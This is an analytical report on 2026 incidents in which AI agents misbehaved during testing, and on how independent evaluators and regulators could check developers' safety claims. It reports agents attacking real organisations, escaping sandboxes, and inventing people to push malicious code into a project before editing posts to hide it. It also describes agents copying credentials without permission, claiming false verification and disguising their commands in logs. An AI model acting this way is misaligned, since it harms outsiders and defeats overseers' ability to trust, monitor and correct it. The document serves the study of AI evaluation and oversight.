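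Anthropic finds it somewhat encouraging that only the newest model stopped, but cautions that this was not a controlled comparison. The pattern is weak evidence of improvement, since each model faced a different scenario and the newest one stopped in a single run. In AISI's later simulations, each new OpenAI model attacked outsiders more often than the one before.

AISI had its own incident in late July, during a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times on seven models. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and left the internet connection open so that agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented people to vouch for the code and,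 when someone challenged it, edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The project's maintainer rejected the code.

AISI found no resulting harm but admitted that the margin was sometimes narrow. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute had never seen a clearer example of an agent behaving in a sustained, potentially deceptive way towards a real person without specific instructions to deceive. AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made the exercise look impossible to solve by legitimate means. But in others, agents used illegitimate means even though they had the instructions needed to solve it properly.

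In another case that summer, OpenAI's models broke into a real website that shared its name with a fictional company in one of Irregular's tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Irregular's tests also led to incidents with Google's Gemini and a Meta model. According to DHInsights, Meta disclosed in early August that its model had breached an outside company.

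### The reply that the safeguards were off

Developers point out that these incidents happened in test settings that don't reflect ordinary use. The conditions differed from case to case:

| Incident | Production safeguards | Internet access | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Off or reduced | Agents broke out | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's three | Off, but safety training on | Open by mistake | Anthropic, in a later review |
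| AISI's exercise | Cyber classifiers off | Open on purpose | AISI's security team |
| OpenAI models at Irregular | Reduced | Open by mistake | Irregular |

The software developer Simon Willison called AISI's result "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet connection and missing classifiers. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave agents the software and instructions that its coding customers get, and their tendency to compromise off-limits infrastructure in ExploitGym fell to less than 1% of its previous level in the best case. OpenAI also ran the coding product's reviewer model on transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened in its three incidents.

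This is a good reason not to treat the incidents as failure rates for ChatGPT or Claude. They are mainly evidence of how the models tend to behave when a task is hard and there is little supervision. But a hundredfold reduction is less reassuring at scale, since it would still leave seven of 700 attacking agents. A flag also helps only if someone acts on it, and two weeks before the attack, OpenAI's staff had let a flagged run continue.

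The reply also doesn't apply to Anthropic's trusted partners. They use Mythos 5 in a configuration close to the tested one, so the model's disposition matters much more for them.

Agents have also overstepped on tasks that didn't involve hacking. On 8 May an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet but couldn't open the linked files because it had no internet access, so it tried to attack the package service to get online. Customers presumably often give agents broken links and missing files. OpenAI has also reported smaller incidents from GPT-5.6 Sol's everyday work. When a user asked Sol to keep a data job running, it searched for hidden credentials and copied them to another machine without permission. In another case, it wrote in a research draft that an equation had been verified when it knew this was false.

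The reply is also about the product, which matters little to outsiders. If an agent enters their systems or opens files containing their information, it makes no difference to them whether its safeguards were on. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer, and one OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files.

Faulty isolation provides a different excuse, that the model honestly believed it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. It later edited the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic now says that there was clear evidence of the real internet and that the model's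 actions were consistent with knowing this. The experiment is valuable because it made a belief in a simulation less plausible while changing little else. But it covers only one incident, and the edited transcript may still have looked artificial to the model.

### What the counts can support

Two of the reports give enough information to calculate rates. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about 43 per million. AISI's ten out of 122 come to 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 15% if the runs are independent. The second rate is almost 2,000 times the first, even though Mythos 5 was involved in both incidents.

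Much of the difference arises because Anthropic and AISI counted different kinds of runs. Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, across many kinds of test, and most of those runs probably gave it little reason to attack anyone. AISI counted runs of one hard exercise with an open connection. Neither figure is the rate for customers, whose agents might rarely get stuck but have access to company email.

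The AISI figures by model are nine of 43 runs for Mythos 5 and one of 35 for Sol. These runs were not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The gap is therefore weaker evidence of a difference in risk than it would be in independent runs, where chance alone would seldom produce such a gap between equally risky models. Agents influenced each other far more at OpenAI, where a few found a way out and hundreds followed. The 700 attackers are therefore closer to one event than to 700 separate failures.

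For products, often the only evidence is that nothing serious seems to have happened. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but its strength depends on *d*. After a million uses with no known incident, the 95% upper limit on *p* is about 3 per million if someone would notice every incident, and 30 per million if someone would notice only one in ten. The companies that Claude broke into had noticed nothing, so it would be unwise to assume that *d* is high for quiet incidents.

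Even a careful investigation may not settle what happened. METR's team had more than a thousand very long transcripts and couldn't read them all in six days, so it relied heavily on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR says the report discloses any removal important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit.

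The two reports also seem to disagree about whether the agents managed to tamper with the evidence. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised commands it ran, always on a small scale. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own, and they could both be right if they mean different records. The disagreement matters to anyone who relies on transcripts to find incidents.

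According to The Decoder, METR thinks an incident investigation should establish, among other things, which models and safeguards were involved, whether agents deceived people or colluded, whether they would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. An incident report can be enough to identify the models and safeguards. Answering the last two questions requires experiments on the model, like Anthropic's with the edited transcript, and access that outsiders seldom have.

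### How the incidents changed official judgements

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic as saying its arguments "likely still support" the "very low" rating, and concludes that the company was responding to uncertainty rather than new evidence.

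That distinction seems too sharp, because the incidents were new evidence and it was sensible to become less certain in response. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has potentially catastrophic tendencies, and that incidents like these are three times as likely if it does. The incidents should raise the estimate to about 3%. A small change is reasonable because Anthropic had found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and even the worst conduct served the assigned task. But when Anthropic published the new rating, it hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts from AISI's incident, in which its model had deceived real people.

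OpenAI also changed its view of the cause. OpenAI (2026) first announced the Hugging Face breach as a "security incident", but five weeks later it concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. If only security had failed, a better sandbox would be enough, but OpenAI now also plans to change how it trains its models.

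### Models that stay inside the company

In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Earlier that month, OpenAI had presented GPT-6 Astra as an improvement in this respect, so the improvement apparently didn't carry over to the next version.

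The decision counts in OpenAI's favour, since it dropped a planned release after its tests found a fault. It also gives outsiders a rare example of a model that was presumably capable enough to sell but not safe enough by its developer's own standard. Outsiders would need both models' results on the same tests of scope to learn whether OpenAI solved the problem in November's GPT-6.2 or contained it.

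Anthropic also doesn't plan to release a model it calls "Model 2", which Axios reports appears to be more powerful than Mythos. Without a stated reason, that decision is weaker evidence about safety, since a company may also keep a model private because of cost or because it is only a research prototype.

A record that covers only released models is biased if developers withhold the ones that misbehave. Suppose a developer trains ten models, each more capable than the last, and three of them often overstep their limits. If it withholds those three, outsiders see seven releases in which capability rose and behaviour stayed good. They might conclude that training a more capable model poses little risk to safety, even though three of the ten models behaved badly. Withholding those models is good for customers, but it makes the public record a poor guide to what the developer's next training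 run will produce.

It also leaves out systems that can do harm before release. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack would not appear in a table of released models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable misaligned model can already do damage in training or internal tests. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing to start during training. Some of them now get only a few days with a model before its release.

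## Independent checks that would test the claim

An evaluator with three days of access to a near-final model can't settle whether it is both highly capable and strictly safe. Most of the confounds in the published evidence have known remedies, so a better test isn't especially hard to design, but getting the access to run it is harder.

### A test protocol

A tester who is independent of the developer would take these steps:

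1. Fix the configuration that customers get and record it in full, including the system prompt, reasoning setting and computing budget. Otherwise the scores may describe a product that nobody uses.
2. Register the tests, measures, pass marks and stopping rules before the first run. This prevents the tester or the developer from choosing the favourable results afterwards.
3. Measure capability and safety on that same configuration, so that a high capability score can't come from one version and a high safety score from another.
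4. Repeat the tests with the safeguards off. Both arms then share the same training, so better training can't hide what the safeguards cost.
5. Include harmless requests that look suspicious. A system can otherwise appear safer by refusing more.
6. Use secret test items in realistic settings. This rules out memorised answers and makes the test harder to recognise, though the tester should still measure how often the model recognises it.
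7. Give attackers a stated budget of time, money and attempts. A good result then can't come from attackers who gave up early without anyone knowing.
8. Score cheating as failure on the capability tests, and count it as misconduct in the safety results. A less honest model then gains nothing.
9. Publish the result of every run, including failed and abandoned ones, so that nobody can report only the best of several attempts.
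10. Repeat the tests after release, because the developer may have changed the model or its safeguards, and attackers will have learned more.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators state the claim they are testing and the exact setup. Current practice falls well short of this. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

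Registration in advance, or pre-registration, is standard in medical trials, and the arithmetic shows why it matters here. Suppose a new model is exactly as safe as the old one, and a tester runs 20 independent safety tests, each with a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64%.

A developer that picks its headline result after seeing all the results can usually find a favorable one. Stopping rules matter for the same reason. If a tester checks for a significant difference at the 5% level after each fifth of the planned runs and stops as soon as one appears, the risk of a false finding rises from 5% to about 14%.

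The tester can register secret questions without revealing them by publishing a cryptographic hash of the file that contains them, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents. It also helps to run some tests through ordinary customer accounts, since a developer that knows which traffic comes from the tester could give the tester a different configuration from the one customers get, even by accident.

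In the arm without safeguards, turning off classifiers and monitors leaves the model's refusal training in place, so the tester also needs a helpful-only version to measure dangerous capability. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) show why both kinds of result matter, using models that are now old. They lacked helpful-only versions, so they measured chemistry knowledge with questions harmless enough to get past the filters, then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the knowledge questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it answered only 45% of the knowledge questions correctly. A test of refusals alone would have rated o1 and Gemini about the same, although o1 would be the more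 dangerous of the two if its refusals failed.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer announces Heron 2 as its most capable and safest model. (Heron 2, its predecessor Heron 1 and all the figures in this example are invented.) An outside tester registers the following plan:

- 4,000 secret work tasks, 400 of them in biology and computer security, for Heron 2 as sold and again with its safeguards off
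- 2,000 harmless requests on sensitive subjects
- 10,000 attack attempts each on Heron 1 as sold, Heron 2 as sold and Heron 2 without safeguards, in a simulated company where the tester can put a price on the damage
- 30,000 varied agent tasks in which Heron 2, as sold, has a chance to overstep its instructions
- five expert teams, each with a month and $200,000, that try to find a universal jailbreak

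The table gives the pass mark for each reading of the claim, with one result that would support it and one that would refute it.

| Reading | Registered pass mark | Supporting result | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint performance | As sold, solves at least 70% of tasks, helps at most 2% of attacks and refuses at most 2% of harmless requests | 74%, 0.8% and 1% | 62%, 0.8% and 1%, although it solves 76% with safeguards off |
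| Low cost | Safeguards remove at most 4 points overall and 10 in any field, and stop at least 90% of successful attacks | 2 points overall, 5 in biology and security, 95% stopped | 2 points overall, 20 in biology and security, 95% stopped |
| Keeping pace | Expected damage per attack attempt is no higher than for Heron 1 | $400, against $600 for Heron 1 | $960, against $600 for Heron 1 |
| Strict safety | Fewer than 1 serious overstep in 10,000 agent tasks, and no universal jailbreak within the budget | No oversteps, and all five teams fail | Seven or more oversteps, or one team succeeds |

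If safeguards lower a model's score by two percentage points on a test of 4,000 tasks, they block 80 tasks. Few customers will notice if those 80 are spread across every field, but if all of them are among the 400 tasks in biology and security, specialists in those fields lose a fifth of what the model could do for them. A tester who hadn't registered a limit on the loss in each field could honestly report a small average loss in both cases.

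Using the same tasks in both arms also makes the comparison more precise. If the arms give different results on 10% of the tasks, the 95% interval for a two-point loss is roughly 1 to 3 points. With a separate set of 4,000 tasks for each arm, the interval would be about twice as wide.

To check whether safety is keeping pace with capability, the tester multiplies the share of attacks that succeed by the damage per success. For Heron 1, the expected damage per attack is 3% × $20,000 = $600. Heron 2 lets only 0.8% of attacks through, so the result depends on how much more damage each success does. At $50,000 per success, the expected damage falls to $400, and at $120,000 it rises to $960. These damage estimates are the weakest part of the test, because a simulated company is a crude stand-in for the real world. Experts would argue about the estimates, but they would have to do so before anyone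 knew which ones favoured the developer.

The test of the strict reading could also be inconclusive. If Heron 2's true rate of serious oversteps were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing none in 30,000 tasks would be about 5%, and the chance of seeing seven or more about 3%. Seeing none would therefore be fairly convincing evidence that the true rate is lower than 1 in 10,000, and seeing seven or more that it is higher. Anything from one to six would leave the question open, and the plan has to state in advance whether the tester will then run more tasks.

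The strict reading's claim about safety under attack is much harder to support. Even if all five teams fail, a sixth such team could have up to a 45% chance of succeeding, because five teams with that chance would all fail about 5% of the time (0.55<sup>5</sup>). The tester would need 29 failed teams to bring that upper limit below 10%. So five teams can be enough to refute strict safety under attack, but if they all fail, that supports it only weakly.

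### What outside evaluators can do now

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared what the companies let outside evaluators do. Most of the information in this table comes from the companies' own survey answers.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest continuous access before release | 2–3 weeks | 3–5 weeks | Over 5 weeks | Not given |
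| Least protected version shared | Helpful-only | Safety filters off | Helpful-only | Helpful-only |
| Caps on use | Not given | Yes | Yes | None |
| Evaluators' right to publish | Free after release, for tests of the released model | Not given | After company review | Free after release |

The institute found no mention of such arrangements at Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Access alone doesn't make a model safe. xAI reported the longest access in the table and shared a helpful-only version, but its Grok models did badly in the 2026 tests of jailbreaks and cheating.

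The time testers get before release has apparently shortened since then, to a few days in some cases. Testers also told Axios in July 2026 that they often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage cap. If each of the 30,000 agent tasks in the invented plan takes an hour, the tester has to run about 60 at a time to finish in three weeks, and more than 400 at a time to finish in three days. Under a tight cap, the tester has to cut tasks, starting with those needed to test the strict reading.

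METR ran two large exercises in 2026 with quite different rights to publish. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models, with the raw chain of thought, and non-public information about how they used AI. The companies could redact that information but had no right to approve the industry-wide report. They could also leave the exercise at any point before approving the release of their information, and METR wouldn't announce it, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between companies. That is understandable in a pilot that depended on their goodwill, but a claim to have the world's safest model can't be tested without them.

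The second exercise covered only Anthropic and assessed how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR worked with internal data and employee interviews for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but it concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Giving an evaluator deeper access can therefore leave the public with less evidence to check.

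Some of METR's work in the same period had stricter terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it pays its outside evaluators. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it acknowledges in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access and computing credit.

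### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. By December, the two companies had acted rather differently.

Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. That seems right, because an evaluator with a large commercial relationship to protect has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to.

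The arrangement with METR is stronger. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Others, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

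METR's list of publications, *Updates*, includes no report from the embedded team up to 5 November. METR published two reports on Anthropic that day, but they come from the separate exercise on research speed, which began before the pledge.

OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations:

- Apollo Research will study whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice.
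- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find problems during training.

These are useful questions, but the access falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff get access to a handful of models and their raw chains of thought, and OpenAI decides on any request for further access. Transluce takes no payment. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so its report won't add to the public record on unreleased models. The full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

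Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer engagement involving six people over four months. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that OpenAI must agree to the models, periods and questions that Apollo examines, and selects the employees Apollo may talk to. OpenAI can withhold evidence for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not just because it is unfavourable. Apollo will publish two reports and can describe the limits on its work and how any redactions affect its conclusions.

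thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but considers them a retreat from Altman's pledge. He points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed make a similar complaint. OpenAI attributes the dismissals to violations of its rules on sensitive information, while two of the researchers believe that the cause was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Whoever is right, OpenAI's remaining staff may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

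Transluce's pilot should finish around mid-January 2027 and Apollo's some time later, so neither will have produced a final report by the end of 2026. The OpenAI assessments cover alignment and safeguards, but none would measure capability and safety together, and nobody in the programme is assigned to measure how much ordinary work the safeguards prevent. METR might have enough access at Anthropic to make such a comparison, but its stated job is to assess risk. The protocol deals poorly with models that recognise tests and hide their misconduct. The embedded teams are better placed to deal with them because this takes training records and snapshots, which no customer account provides.

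### The accord, state laws and the European Union

The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 commits six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) to working with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The wording lets each company decide what the auditor examines. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its November pilots as part of its commitments under the accord. If those pilots are enough, a company can comply without producing any evidence on capability and safety together.

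Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July. The law requires developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits every year from 1 January 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). These are compliance audits, so an auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised even if those tests were weak or covered the wrong configuration. The law would produce evidence for the combined claim only if the company's commitments included the right measurements. A federal law could also override it before the first audit. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have displaced significant parts of state AI law.

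Two California bills from the 2025–26 session address who checks AI developers and their systems. In their 2025 texts, SB 813 would have the state designate private bodies to certify whether developers have adequately reduced their risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow conflict-of-interest rules. Better auditors would make any published result more believable, but neither text requires testing capability and safety together. A certifying body under SB 813 could choose to require it.

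The European Commission has the strongest legal power of the bodies discussed here. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, demand access to the model, and fine a company that refuses. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also commit to outside evaluation of models that pose systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, they must give evaluators enough time, computing power, and access, including to the chain of thought and the model version with the fewest safety measures. The code makes exceptions for models that are as safe as one already assessed and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator.

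The Commission could use these powers to run most of the protocol, including the arm without safeguards. But its concern is compliance and systemic risk, so it has little reason to measure how many harmless requests a chatbot refuses. It also has no general duty to publish the scores, so a customer who wants to check an advertisement might not be able to see them.

### Objections

Developers object that outside tests could expose trade secrets. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions to METR's autumn report by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group*, 2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. This is a good argument for keeping training methods secret, but it hardly applies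 to the test scores of a product that anyone can buy. Competitors would learn almost nothing useful from knowing that Heron 2's safeguards lowered its biology score by 20 points, though the result might embarrass the developer.

Technical measures can also protect both the evaluator and the developer. AVERI, an auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, has piloted a double-blind evaluation with Google DeepMind inside a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment. MINT Research quotes Google DeepMind staff as writing that Google can't see the evaluator's prompts, which would keep the test questions secret even when the developer hosts the model.

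A more serious objection is that published results could contain hazardous detail. Nobody should publish working jailbreaks or a transcript of a successful attack on a hospital. The protocol requires publishing only the outcome of each run, and the tester can show the dangerous transcripts to a government institute in confidence. The tests themselves can also do harm, as they did in the summer's break-ins, so the arm without safeguards needs much stricter isolation than those tests had. The tester could also run only the ordinary work tasks without safeguards and leave the attacks on that version to a few specialised laboratories.

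Independent testing can also be expensive. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp builds evaluations, told Axios that a truly hard hacking benchmark would need unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. The hypothetical plan would need $1 million for its five expert teams, plus about $5 million for its 30,000 agent tasks if each task cost $168, as AISI's long hacking runs with GPT-6.2 Astra did. Most everyday tasks would cost far less. For a developer just above the Illinois threshold, $6 million is 1.2% of annual revenue, which is a lot for one model but not prohibitive. An evaluator would find it much harder to pay. METR, one of the best funded, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but that money must also fund its other work.

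Evaluators already depend on the companies whose models they test, and payment from developers would make their independence harder to protect. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". METR admits that this was true of its spring exercise, from which it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

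The best reply is METR's record of disagreeing with a company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic expanded METR's access in October, so the criticism evidently didn't end the relationship. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This record is encouraging, but it covers only one evaluator and one company, and it can't show how many criticisms other evaluators have softened or never written down.

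A legal right of access would reduce this dependence, as would a common fund that developers pay into and that chooses the evaluators. The Illinois law provides neither, since each developer will commission its own auditor.
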